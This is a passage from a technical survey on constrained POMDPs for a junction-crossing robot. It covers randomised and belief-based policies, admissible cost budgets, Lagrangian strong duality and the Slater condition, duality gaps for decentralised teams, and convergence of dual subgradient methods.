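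1. Compute the occupancy measure y of π. It satisfies the flow constraint, because the next belief depends only on the current belief and action, whatever came before.
2. Let y(b) be the total number of visits to b, and define σ(a | b) = y(b, a) / y(b). Where y(b) = 0, any choice will do.
3. Substitute y(b, a) = y(b) σ(a | b) into the flow constraint. The result is y(b′) = ρ(b′) + γ Σ_b y(b) P_σ(b′ | b), where P_σ is the transition rule for an agent that follows σ. The visit counts of σ satisfy the same equation.
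4. The equation has only one solution. The difference z between two solutions would satisfy z(b′) = γ Σ_b z(b) P_σ(b′ | b). Adding up absolute values over all b′ shows that the total size of z is at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, z must be zero.
5. The policies π and σ therefore visit each belief equally often and take each action there equally often. Their rewards are equal, and so are all K costs.

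Zaccaria and colleagues use this argument for a finite approximation of the CPOMDP. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) gives the general result for continuous states and traces it to a 1988 proof by Borkar.

The effect appears only over a longer run, so suppose the junction robot meets a new, independent junction at every step, whether or not it crossed the last one, with γ = 0.95 and a budget of 3. One history-dependent policy always crosses on "clear", and crosses on "occupied" only if the previous reading was also "occupied". The discounted number of "occupied" readings is 0.38 × 20 = 7.6, and this policy crosses on 0.38² × 19 ≈ 2.74 of them. The matching belief policy ignores the previous reading and crosses on "occupied" with probability 2.74 / 7.6 = 0.361. Both policies have a reward of 15.14 and a cost of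 2.93.

Only the averages have to match, and policies with equal averages can spread their collisions very differently, as in the ten-junction shift. A designer who cares about that spread can't assume that acting on the belief alone is enough.

The proof also depends on discounting, at step 4. Without discounting, a matching stationary policy may not exist, as Feinberg and colleagues point out. The result still holds in absorbing problems, where a single finite bound on the expected length of a run applies to every policy. This covers most missions with an undiscounted failure cost, provided the reward is also undiscounted.

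A policy that acts on the belief alone may be suboptimal when the reward is discounted and the cost is not. Suppose the reward is discounted at 0.95, the cost is undiscounted, and the robot reads "occupied" at two successive junctions. Crossing only at the first has the same expected cost as crossing at each with probability 1/2, but earns 1 instead of 0.975. A stationary belief policy can't distinguish the two occasions, so the policy needs to depend on the step number as well as the belief.

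### Why the policy may have to randomise

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. When states and actions are finite, the points of all policies fill the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) cites this result from earlier work. At the single junction, the hull is a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (0.06, 0.62), (0.30, 1) and (0.24, 0.38).

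The budget is a vertical line at 0.1, and the robot may use any point on or to the left of it. The highest such point is where the line cuts the upper edge, one sixth of the way from "cross on clear" at (0.06, 0.62) to "always cross" at (0.30, 1). This point gives the optimal reward of 0.683. No deterministic policy lies there, and the best corner within the budget has a reward of only 0.62. Randomising would gain nothing if the budget were exactly 0.06, because the line would pass through a corner, or if it were at least 0.30, because the budget would no longer rule out any policy.

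Kim and colleagues give an example in which the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs. The agent can cash in a prize once, at a cost of 1. The prize is initially worth 1, but each step the agent waits, there is a 10% chance that it becomes worthless without the agent knowing. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.95, a deterministic agent would exceed the budget by acting at once. It has to wait one step, which lowers the discounted cost to 0.9, and then earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. An agent that acts immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never acts, earns 0.95 on average. The early method of Isom, Meyn and Braatz searches only deterministic policies, so it can't find this solution.

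An operator who insists on a deterministic policy should therefore let it use the history. In the long run of junctions with a budget of 3, the best deterministic policy that uses only the belief crosses on "clear" and earns 12.4. The policy that crosses after two "occupied" readings in a row is also deterministic but earns 15.14. The optimal policy, which crosses on "occupied" with probability 0.375, earns 15.25. The previous reading gives no information about the current junction. It helps only because it varies unpredictably, so the robot can use it in place of a random number.

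### How much randomness is enough

With a single budget, the agent needs to randomise at one belief at most, between two actions. Suppose the policy reaches n beliefs. The linear programme then has n flow equations and K budget constraints, and a solution at a corner of its feasible region has at most n + K positive variables. Each belief needs at least one action, which leaves at most K extra actions in total, so one when K = 1. Kim and colleagues quote this bound from Altman's monograph, and *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) extends it to countably many states.

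The agent may still return to that one belief many times and draw a new random number each time. The 1996 paper also proves that some optimal policy makes at most K random choices in any run and becomes deterministic and stationary after some step. In the long sequence of junctions, such a policy always crosses on an "occupied" reading during the first nine steps, does so with probability about 1/6 at the tenth, and never does so after that. It also earns 15.25, but it takes all the extra risk at the beginning.

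With continuous states the bound is looser. Feinberg and colleagues show that some optimal policy randomizes among at most K + 1 actions in each state, but it may randomize in infinitely many states. Their proof converts a mixture of K + 1 deterministic policies into a single stationary one. In each state, the weight on a policy's action is the share of visits to that state that come from that policy, so the weights change from state to state. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, drop the continuity and compactness conditions of earlier results. They show that K + 2 actions per state are enough to match the reward and K costs of any policy, optimal or not.

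Randomisation is unnecessary if the problem is atomless, meaning that no single state has positive probability at the start or after any action. Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that a deterministic stationary policy can then match the reward and costs of any other policy, because the variation in the state replaces the random number. As Kim and colleagues explain, a finite CPOMDP is never atomless, because the agent starts from one belief and each action leads to at most as many new beliefs as there are observations. A sensor that returned a continuous score could make the problem atomless. The robot would then cross whenever its belief in an occupied junction was below some threshold, and the designer could tune the threshold to use up the budget exactly. But the sensor has to be informative in every situation, because a reading that is equally likely in all states leaves the agent with one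 predictable belief.

### When an optimum exists

If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs and some policy meets the budgets, the linear programme has a solution. For countably many reachable beliefs, *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) shows that stationary policies are optimal and that a linear programme with countably many variables finds one. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) prove that an optimal policy exists even when the hidden state is continuous, if observations are countable, actions are finite and costs are bounded. Their result covers teams of agents, with a single agent as a special case.

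With continuous actions or observations, the best reward may be a limit that no policy reaches. For example, a robot that earns more the faster it drives, but must stay strictly below 1 metre per second, has no best speed. The general theory uses Borel spaces, a broad class that includes the real line and the set of beliefs. Feinberg and colleagues assume that the actions available in each state form a compact set, which excludes the robot example. They also assume that transition probabilities vary continuously and that, in the limit, the reward never jumps down and costs never jump up. The possible distributions over runs then form a compact set, and at least one of them attains the maximum. *Constrained Markov control processes in Borel spaces* (Hernández-Lerma and González-Hernández, 2000) gives conditions under which the problem has a solution and is equivalent to a linear programme,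 even when costs are unbounded.

For a CPOMDP, these conditions apply to the transitions between beliefs, so they depend on the sensor. *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (2018) shows that belief transitions have the required weak continuity if, among other conditions, a small change in the state changes the probability of every set of readings only slightly, uniformly over all sets. If the sensor is continuous only in a weaker sense, the belief transitions can fail to be weakly continuous. *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost* (2017) lists two sensor models that satisfy the stronger condition. One adds noise with a continuous density to a continuous function of the state. The other has countably many readings, each with a probability that varies continuously with the state.

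### When the belief needs a running budget

In a constrained POMDP, an optimal belief policy is optimal only for the starting belief it was computed for. If a robot starts at the single junction with belief 0.632 and follows the earlier policy, crossing with probability 1/6, its expected cost is 0.105, which exceeds the budget of 0.1. It should instead cross with probability 0.158. An unconstrained agent doesn't have this problem because one policy can be optimal from every belief.

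A planner also can't work out the right action at a later belief in isolation. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a rover that chooses between two tunnels under a budget of 5. Both tunnels have an expected cost of 5, but tunnel A earns 12 in expectation and tunnel B earns 10, so the optimal policy enters A. Half the time, the rover then finds signs of rocks, and continuing will cost 8. The policy continues anyway, because A costs only 2 in the other half of runs. A planner that considered only the belief after finding signs of rocks and the budget of 5 would turn back. This is why *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that many approximation methods built on dynamic programming can't be applied directly to constrained problems.

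Planners that work step by step therefore keep a second number next to the belief, the expected cost that the agent may still incur. Kim and colleagues call it the admissible cost, a term they take from Piunovskiy and Mao. It starts at d₀ = d and changes by the rule

dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

With γ = 0.95 and d₀ = 1, crossing after "clear" uses 0.097 and leaves an allowance of 0.951 for the next step. Staying uses nothing, and the allowance grows to 1.053 because later costs are discounted. The rule subtracts the expected cost under the belief, since the agent may never find out the actual cost.

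Carrying the same allowance into every branch is not optimal, though. With a budget of 0.08 at the single junction, an allowance of 0.08 after either reading limits the robot to crossing with probability 0.827 on "clear" and 0.127 on "occupied", for a reward of 0.561. The optimal policy uses more than 0.08 after "clear", where crossing has a low expected cost, and less after "occupied", for a reward of 0.652. An exact method must therefore choose both an action and how to divide the allowance between observations.

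In some problems, the requirement itself depends on the cost so far. The recursive constraints proposed in the rover paper require that, after every history, the cost so far plus the expected future cost stay within the original budget. Two histories with the same belief may then have different remaining allowances, so a policy generally needs both the belief and the allowance. If any policy meets the constraints, a deterministic optimal policy exists. This is because the constraint applies again after the agent has drawn its action, so each action in a random choice must satisfy it individually, and the agent can take the best one.

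Under a limit on tail risk, the policy instead needs the running total of actual costs described earlier. If the agent observes each cost as it occurs, it should also use that cost to update its belief. For example, a collision is good evidence that the junction was occupied.

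## When does a Lagrange multiplier replace the constraint without loss?

Tracking a running allowance alongside the belief makes the planning problem harder. A Lagrange multiplier makes it easier by replacing the budget with a penalty of λ ≥ 0 per unit of cost, which leaves an ordinary POMDP to solve. The fixed penalty at the junction also worked this way and failed, but now the planner searches over values of λ. For a single agent, the best λ recovers the highest reward available within the budget. It does not always recover a policy that earns that reward, because policies can still tie at that λ.

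### Pricing the cost

Let V_R(π) and V_C(π) be the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy π. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ (V_C(π) − d).

A policy that overspends pays λ for each unit above the budget, and a policy that underspends earns λ for each unit it saves. With K budgets, each has its own multiplier and its own term. The dual function is the best value that any policy can reach at a given price:

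D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

When λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so computing D(λ) means solving a POMDP with reward R − λC. This POMDP has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the belief, and the planner can use any ordinary POMDP solver.

D(λ) is never below p\*, the best reward within the budget. If π is feasible, then V_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) is at least V_R(π). D(λ) is at least L(π, λ), and therefore at least the reward of every feasible policy. This result, called weak duality, holds for any set of policies, however restricted.

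At the junction, each deterministic policy gives a straight line in λ. Always crossing gives 1 − 0.2λ, crossing only on "clear" gives 0.62 + 0.04λ, and never crossing gives 0.1λ. (Crossing only on "occupied" is never best.) The dual function D(λ) is the highest of these lines at each λ.

| Price λ | Best policy at that price | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always cross | 1 |
| 1 | Always cross | 0.80 |
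| 1.58 | Always cross, or cross on "clear" | 0.683 |
| 2 | Cross on "clear" | 0.70 |
| 5 | Cross on "clear" | 0.82 |
| 12 | Never cross | 1.20 |

Every row gives an upper limit on the reward of any feasible policy. For example, the row for λ = 2 lets a planner conclude that the deterministic policy with a reward of 0.62 is at most 0.08 short of the optimum, without having found the optimum. The lowest limit is 0.683, at λ = 0.38/0.24 ≈ 1.58, where the lines for "always cross" and "cross on clear" meet. This equals the reward of the optimal randomised policy, so the duality gap (the difference between the minimum of D and p\*) is zero, which is called strong duality.

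### Why one agent has no gap

Each policy is again a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. A line of slope λ through the point (c, r) meets the vertical budget line c = d at height r − λ(c − d), which is the Lagrangian. The highest such line that touches the set of policies crosses the budget line at height D(λ). Minimising D means tilting this line until the crossing is as low as possible. A convex set has no dent in its upper edge, but if a nonconvex set has one at the budget, the line bridges it and crosses the budget line above the reward of every feasible policy.

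For one agent, the set is convex because the agent can mix policies. If it draws π₁ with probability μ and π₂ otherwise, its expected reward and cost are weighted averages of those of π₁ and π₂, so the mixture lies on the segment between their points. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion for CMDPs through occupancy measures, which form a convex, compact set.

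The proof needs one more property, that the set contains its own boundary. Suppose there are finitely many actions and countably many observations. There are then countably many histories, and a policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each of them. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, use a standard theorem of topology (Tychonoff's) to show that the set of all such policies is compact. With bounded rewards and costs, discounting makes V_R and V_C continuous on this set, so the achievable pairs of cost and reward are compact too. Strong duality then follows for any feasible problem:

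1. Let A be the set of pairs (c, r) for which some policy has a cost of at most c and a reward of at least r. A is convex and closed.
2. Choose any ε > 0. The point (d, p\* + ε) is outside A, since no feasible policy earns more than p\*. A straight line therefore separates this point from A, with a little room on both sides.
3. The line is not vertical. A vertical line would put every policy's cost above d, but some policy is feasible.
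4. The line does not slope downwards, because A includes everything to the right of any of its points. Call its slope λ. All of A lies below the line, so r − λ(c − d) < p\* + ε for every pair in A, and D(λ) ≤ p\* + ε.
5. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and D never falls below p\*, the lowest value that D approaches is p\*.

With several budgets, a hyperplane takes the place of the line and the argument is otherwise the same.

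### What the Slater condition adds

The proof gives a multiplier for each ε, but these multipliers may grow without limit as ε shrinks. If they do, the duality gap is still zero, but no finite multiplier makes the optimal value of the Lagrangian equal to that of the constrained problem.

A small change to the junction example produces this case. Suppose a parked van may block the junction for the whole episode, and the robot may take as many readings as it likes, one per step, before it crosses. The budget is zero. No number of "clear" readings brings the belief in a van down to zero, so a feasible robot never crosses and p\* = 0. But at any finite λ, the robot does better by taking readings and crossing once it is sure enough. At λ = 100, three "clear" readings in a row are enough, because they lower the belief to 0.0067 and crossing then gains about 0.33. At λ = 1000, it takes five. D(λ)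 is therefore positive at every finite λ and approaches zero only as λ goes to infinity.

This can't happen in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, because the problem is a finite linear programme and has an optimal multiplier whenever it is feasible. It can happen even with very few hidden states in a CPOMDP, because the robot can reach infinitely many beliefs.

The Slater condition rules it out. The condition requires some policy π̃ whose cost is at most d − ξ, for a margin ξ > 0. At every price,

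D(λ) ≥ L(π̃, λ) ≥ V_R(π̃) + λξ.

The right-hand side grows with λ, so very high prices cannot minimise D, and the search can stay within a bounded interval. D is continuous, so it has a minimum there, at some λ\*. Strong duality gives D(λ\*) = p\*, and rearranging gives

λ\* ≤ (p\* − V_R(π̃)) / ξ.

The bound is the reward lost by using the Slater policy π̃, divided by its margin ξ. With several budgets, the bound applies to the sum of the multipliers, and π̃ must satisfy every budget with a margin of at least ξ.

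Never crossing is the obvious Slater policy at the junction. It earns 0 and has a margin of 0.1, so λ\* ≤ 0.683/0.1 = 6.83, which is more than four times the true value. Crossing on "clear" gives a better bound. Its margin is only 0.04, but it gives up only 0.063 of reward, so λ\* ≤ 0.063/0.04 = 1.58. This bound is tight because crossing on "clear" also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ\*. A cautious policy that still earns some reward may therefore give a much better bound than the safest policy.

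A designer does not know p\* in advance and must replace it with a larger value. Khan and Subramanian use the best value the objective could take at every step. Zaccaria and colleagues, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, use a limit of 2/(ξ(1 − γ)), which is twice what the argument above requires and leaves some room above λ\*. In the long run of junctions with γ = 0.95 and a budget of 3, never crossing has a margin of 3, so this formula gives a limit of 13.3. Using the true optimum of 15.25 would give 5.08, while the actual multiplier is again 1.58.

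Under the Slater condition, the duality gap closes without the compactness argument. The best reward is a concave function of the budget, so it can jump only at the lower end of its domain, where the budget equals the lowest achievable cost. The Slater condition keeps the budget above that cost by a positive margin. The guarantee that some policy attains p\* still comes from compactness.

### The multiplier as the value of a larger budget

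Suppose the designer changes the budget from d to d + δ. Any policy π that meets the new budget satisfies

V_R(π) ≤ D(λ\*) + λ\*(V_C(π) − d) ≤ p\* + λ\*δ.

Each unit of extra budget therefore raises the best reward by at most λ\*, and each unit cut from the budget lowers it by at least λ\*. At the junction, raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.12 raises the reward by 0.02 × 1.58 ≈ 0.032, to 0.715. The robot makes about 1.58 more crossings for each additional collision allowed. A designer who considers this a poor trade has reason to lower the budget.

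This rate stays the same for budgets between 0.06 and 0.30. Below 0.06, the robot can't cross every time it observes "clear", and the optimal value rises by 10.3 per unit of budget. Above 0.30, more budget doesn't raise the value. At 0.06, every multiplier between 1.58 and 10.3 minimises D, so the optimal multiplier is not unique. The optimal policy there is deterministic, and a solver finds it with any multiplier strictly inside that range.

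Zaccaria and colleagues use the same kind of inequality to account for errors in a model. Slightly misjudging costs has the same effect as changing the budget, and the multiplier limits the resulting loss of reward. The bound on the multiplier has ξ in the denominator, so the guarantee is weakest for problems with a small safety margin.

### Policy classes that leave a gap

Designers often restrict the agent to deterministic policies, memoryless policies, or a neural network of fixed size. The set of achievable points may then be nonconvex.

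Under the same conditions as before, the duality gap is the reward that the agent loses by being unable to mix policies. Allowing mixtures of the policies in a class does not change the dual function D, because the Lagrangian of a mixture is the average of its policies' Lagrangians and cannot exceed the largest of them. Mixtures do make the set of points convex, so the minimum of D is the best reward that mixtures of the class can earn within the budget.

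If only deterministic policies are allowed at the junction, D is unchanged and its minimum is still 0.683, but the best feasible policy earns 0.62, which leaves a gap of 0.063. Drawing "cross on clear" with probability 5/6 and "always cross" with probability 1/6 closes the gap.

The loss can be much larger when the agent lacks memory, even if it may randomise. Suppose a junction takes two moves to cross, the episode lasts two steps, and the robot has no sensor to tell whether it is at the edge or in the middle. Two moves take it across, with a reward of 1 and an expected cost of 0.3. Two waits give no reward and no cost. One move and one wait, in either order, leave it in the middle, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. A robot without memory has to move with the same probability p at both steps, so its expected reward is p² and its expected cost is 0.3p² + 2p(1 − p). A cost budget of 0.1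 limits p to 0.052 and the expected reward to 0.003. The minimum of the dual function is 0.333, at λ = 3.33. A mixture that decides once, at the start, whether to cross, and crosses with probability 1/3, earns an expected reward of 0.333 at an expected cost of exactly 0.1.

The mixture works only because the robot remembers its decision, so in practice mixing adds memory. This is also true of finite-state controllers, which store one of n internal states between steps. Choosing at random between two of them may take a controller with 2n states. A policy that can use its whole history needs no extra memory, because it can reproduce any mixture by randomising at each step. At the wide junction, it would move with probability 1/3 at the first step and then repeat its first action.

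Neural policies raise a similar problem, since averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss for CMDPs when the networks are rich enough to approximate any policy closely. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose that for every policy, some network has a reward and a cost within ε of it. Take the optimal policy for the tighter budget d − ε. The network that imitates it costs at most d, and loses at most ε of reward in the imitation. Tightening the budget loses at most another λ′ε, where λ′ is the optimal multiplier for the tighter budget. Since the networks' dual function can't exceed the full one, their duality gap is at most

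(1 + λ′) ε.

At the junction with ε = 0.01, this is 0.026. The Slater margin must exceed ε, because otherwise λ′ may not exist.

Under partial observability, a network also needs memory to be rich in this sense. A network that reads only the latest observation fails at the wide junction, however many parameters it has. The dual function also requires the best network for each value of the multiplier, which training is not guaranteed to find.

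### Do decentralised teams have a gap?

Teams of agents that cannot coordinate their random choices are another restricted class. Two results from 2023 and 2024 appear to conflict on whether this restriction matters.

Khan and Subramanian's 2023 preprint studies teams whose members share a goal but observe different things. Each agent picks its action from its own history and any common observations, and randomises independently of the others. Their main theorem is that strong duality holds if observations are countable, actions are finite, the constraint costs are bounded and the objective cost is bounded from below. Khan and Subramanian repeat this theorem in their longer paper, where they also bound the multiplier.

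Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that strong duality can fail for teams that randomise independently, even when every agent sees the full state. Their proof looks at occupancy measures. If two agents choose independently in state s, the visits y must satisfy

y(s, a₁, a₂) · y(s) = y(s, a₁) · y(s, a₂),

where leaving out an action means summing over it. This equation is quadratic, and the average of two solutions usually does not satisfy it. The set of occupancy measures is therefore not convex. A CMDP is a linear programme, and a fully observed team without budgets can find an optimal deterministic policy by standard methods. For independent agents with budgets, Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm.

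Their example has two agents, one state, two actions and γ = 1/2. The agents earn 1 per step when their actions match. One safety score counts the steps on which both choose 0, another counts the steps on which both choose 1, and the discounted total of each score must be at least 1/8. Independent agents do best when both favour the same action and choose it with probability 3/4, which earns 1.25 in total. The dual value is 2, so the gap is 0.75.

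This does not yet refute the preprint, because Chen and colleagues consider only policies that ignore time. The agents in the preprint know their histories, so they can use the step number to coordinate. The example has no gap in this larger class of policies, because if both agents choose 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, they always match, each safety score totals 1, and they earn the full 2.

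Time plays no role in a game with a single step. In one such game, two agents each choose 0 or 1. They want to minimise an objective, as in the preprint's formulation, while keeping the expected cost at or below 0.5.

| Joint action | Objective | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both choose 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The choices differ | 10 | 10 |

If the first step leads to an absorbing state with no further costs, the game meets every assumption of the theorem. It also meets the Slater condition, since both agents can choose 0 at zero cost.

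Because this is a minimisation, the dual function is the lowest value of the objective plus λ(cost − 0.5), and the planner maximises it over λ. "Both choose 0" gives 1 − 0.5λ and "both choose 1" gives 0.5λ. Mismatches are never best, so the dual function is the lower of these two lines. It is highest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.5.

Agents that choose independently cannot get the objective below 1. Let r be the probability that both choose 1 and m the probability that they differ. Both choose 0 with probability 1 − r − m, so the objective is 1 − r − m + 10m = 1 − r + 9m, which is below 1 only if r > 9m. If the agents choose 1 with probabilities x and y, then r = xy and m = x + y − 2xy. Since x + y is at least 2√r, r > 9m requires r to be above (18/19)² ≈ 0.90, but the budget limits r to 0.5. The best independent choice is therefore for both agents to choose 0, which gives an objective of 1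 and a gap of 0.5, so the preprint's theorem is false for this game.

The error is in the use of convexity. Khan and Subramanian let each agent draw its policy from its own distribution, so the team's distribution is a product of the agents' distributions (a factorised measure). They then apply a minimax theorem that requires a convex function on a convex set. They argue that the Lagrangian is convex because the expectation under an average of two distributions is the average of the two expectations. This property of expectations holds, but the set of factorised measures is not convex, because an average of two factorised measures is usually not factorised. In the game, "both choose 0" and "both choose 1" are factorised. Under their equal average, each agent's choice is random but the two choices always match, which is impossible for agents that choose independently.

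Averaging each agent's distribution separately keeps the measure factorised, but the Lagrangian is no longer convex. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 0.5 both when the agents both choose 0 and when they both choose 1. At the midpoint of these two policies, each agent independently chooses 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The expected objective and the expected cost are then both 5.25, so the Lagrangian is 5.25 + 4.75 = 10. A convex function could be no higher than 0.5 at that midpoint.

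The conference version, *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*, instead defines the problem so that the team draws one complete set of policies from a joint distribution that need not factorise, and each agent follows its part. An average of joint distributions is also a joint distribution, so the set of these distributions is convex and the proof works. In the game, the team would draw "both choose 0" or "both choose 1" with equal probability, giving an objective of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5.

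| Source | What each agent sees | How the team randomises | Does strong duality hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Subramanian, preprint | Its own history and common observations | Each agent independently | Not in the one-step game, despite the theorem |
| Khan and Subramanian, conference version | Its own history and common observations | One joint draw at the start | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | The full state | Each agent independently | Not in general |

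The conference theorem and the counterexamples are therefore compatible. At a fixed multiplier, the team faces a problem without budgets, for which some deterministic set of policies is optimal, so a shared random draw doesn't change the dual function. The draw changes only what the team can achieve, and the duality gap is what the team loses without it. Many robot teams can easily share a draw, since an operator can load the same random seed into every robot before each mission. For teams that can't do this, the dual value is a bound that may be unattainable.

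Such teams also have reason to be wary of algorithms that search for a multiplier. For one standard such method, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the constraint violation that includes twice the duality gap, a term that does not shrink as the method runs longer. In their example, every policy the method produces is infeasible. They propose a method without multipliers, which improves a safety score whenever one falls too far short and otherwise improves the reward. In that example, it comes close to the optimum from suitable starting points. In another example, the multiplier method finds the optimum in one iteration, while the alternative can stay infeasible forever.

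The preprint's proof is valid as written for a single agent, because every distribution over one agent's policies counts as factorised, so averaging these distributions always gives another factorised one. Strong duality therefore holds for a CPOMDP with countably many observations and finitely many actions, even if the hidden state is continuous. If the Slater condition also holds, there is a finite optimal multiplier. For independent teams, an optimal policy still exists whenever some policy is feasible, because that result depends on compactness, not convexity.

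## Does a converging multiplier yield a policy that meets the budget?

A converging multiplier does not by itself yield a policy that meets the budget. The standard search for the best multiplier λ\* produces a new policy at every step, and these policies can keep switching between too cautious and too risky even as the multiplier settles. The last policy may therefore exceed the budget even though the average of the policies meets it. Several remedies exist, but most of their guarantees cover only CMDPs with finitely many states.

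### The dual subgradient method

The dual function D is convex, so a planner can look for its minimum by moving λ downhill in small steps. The dual subgradient method starts from λ₀ = 0 with a step size η > 0 and repeats three lines for k = 0, 1, 2, …:

1. Solve the POMDP with reward R − λₖC, and call the resulting policy πₖ.
2. Compute its expected cost V_C(πₖ).
3. Set λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(V_C(πₖ) − d)).

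The price goes up after a policy that overspends and down after one that underspends. D may have a kink where two policies tie, so line 3 can't rely on a derivative. It relies on the fact that πₖ is still available at any other price λ, which gives

D(λ) ≥ L(πₖ, λ) = D(λₖ) + (λ − λₖ)(d − V_C(πₖ)).

The number d − V_C(πₖ) is therefore a subgradient of D at λₖ, meaning the slope of a line that touches D at λₖ and never rises above D. A primal-dual method saves computation by replacing line 1 with a small improvement to the current policy, often a single gradient step.

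The convergence rate follows from adding up line 3 over N steps. Each step raises λ by at least η(V_C(πₖ) − d), so the average excess cost satisfies

(1/N) Σₖ (V_C(πₖ) − d) ≤ λ_N / (ηN).

For the reward, let G be the largest possible value of |V_C(π) − d|. Squaring line 3 and adding up shows that λₖ(V_C(πₖ) − d) is at least −ηG²/2 on average. The reward of πₖ is D(λₖ) + λₖ(V_C(πₖ) − d), and D(λₖ) is never below p\*, so

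(1/N) Σₖ V_R(πₖ) ≥ p\* − ηG²/2.

Under the Slater condition, λ_N stays bounded, and a step size proportional to 1/√N makes both errors shrink like 1/√N, so reducing them tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) describes this rate for averaged solutions as optimal for nonsmooth convex problems. Using the average instead of the latest solution is a much older idea, which *On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs* (2015) traces to Shor.

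This argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so it applies to a CPOMDP without changes if line 1 solves the POMDP exactly. If each policy falls short of the best Lagrangian value by up to e, the reward bound gets worse by e.

### Six steps at the junction

With a step size of 1, the junction robot always crosses for the first eight steps, and each step raises the multiplier by 0.2. When the multiplier reaches 1.6, the robot switches to crossing only on "clear", and the multiplier drops to 1.56. The multiplier then cycles through the same six values for ever.

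| Multiplier | Policy at that price | Expected cost | Change in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | Always cross | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| 1.76, 1.72, 1.68, 1.64, 1.60 | Cross on "clear" | 0.06 | −0.04 each time |

Averaged over the cycle, the cost is (0.30 + 5 × 0.06)/6 = 0.1, which equals the budget, and the reward is (1 + 5 × 0.62)/6 = 0.683, which is the optimum. But no policy in the cycle is optimal, because one has a cost three times the budget and the other five earn 0.063 less reward than the optimum.

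A smaller step size doesn't help. At 0.01 the multiplier stays within 0.002 of λ\* ≈ 1.583, but one in six policies is still the one that always crosses. If the step sizes shrink to zero at a suitable rate, the multiplier converges to λ\*, but the policies keep switching. If the run is stopped at an arbitrary moment and the latest policy is deployed, there is a one-in-six chance that its expected cost is 0.30.

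Primal-dual methods can oscillate too. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) plot a standard primal-dual method whose policies keep switching between safe and unsafe on a constrained problem with one state and two actions.

### Mixing the policies

The oldest remedy is to store all N policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode. The guarantee that holds on average over the N policies also holds for this mixture policy. Lu and colleagues object that storing the policies takes a lot of memory, and that the policy drawn may be far over budget because the guarantee holds only on average over the draws.

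The second objection matters less for a planner with a full model, which can use the stored policies' visit counts to convert the mixture into a single belief policy. At the junction, this policy again crosses on "occupied" with probability 1/6. The conversion is harder when the agent is learning and has no reliable visit counts.

Equal weights are also wasteful, because the early policies count as much as the later ones. A small linear programme can choose better weights w from the stored rewards and costs:

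maximise Σᵢ wᵢ V_R(πᵢ) subject to Σᵢ wᵢ V_C(πᵢ) ≤ d, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0.

With K budgets, some optimal solution uses at most K + 1 policies, so the planner can delete the rest. After nine steps at the junction, the store holds eight copies of "always cross" and one of "cross on clear". Weighting all nine copies equally gives a cost of 0.273. The linear programme instead gives the two policies weights of 1/6 and 5/6, which is already optimal. This result depends on accurate values, however. If each stored cost may be too low by e, the mixture may exceed the budget by e.

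A third variant uses the cycle as the policy. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) add the multiplier to the agent's state, keep updating it during operation, and prove that the resulting actions are samples from an optimal policy. A junction robot run this way would meet its budget over a long series of junctions, but the guarantee would be lost if an operator switched off the updates.

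### Removing the tie

Other remedies change the problem so that each multiplier has only one best policy. The most common change adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely. With this term, the best policy varies smoothly with λ, so the policy converges whenever the multiplier does.

At the junction, a robot that believes the junction is occupied with probability b now crosses with probability

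1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − λb)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1 and the same step size of 1, the multiplier stops cycling and converges to 1.84. At that value, the robot crosses with probability 0.167 on "occupied" and almost always on "clear". The cost is exactly 0.1, and the reward is only about 0.0001 below the optimum. With τ = 0.01, the same step size is too large and the multiplier oscillates again. This fits a lemma of Lu and colleagues, which gives a bound on the dual function's curvature that is proportional to 1/τ. Using less entropy regularization reduces the bias but requires smaller steps.

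Lu and Johansson (2015) explain the general principle in *Convergence analysis of approximate primal solutions in dual first-order methods*. If the gradient of the dual function changes smoothly enough, the solution computed at the latest multiplier also converges without averaging, with errors of at most order 1/√k after k steps.

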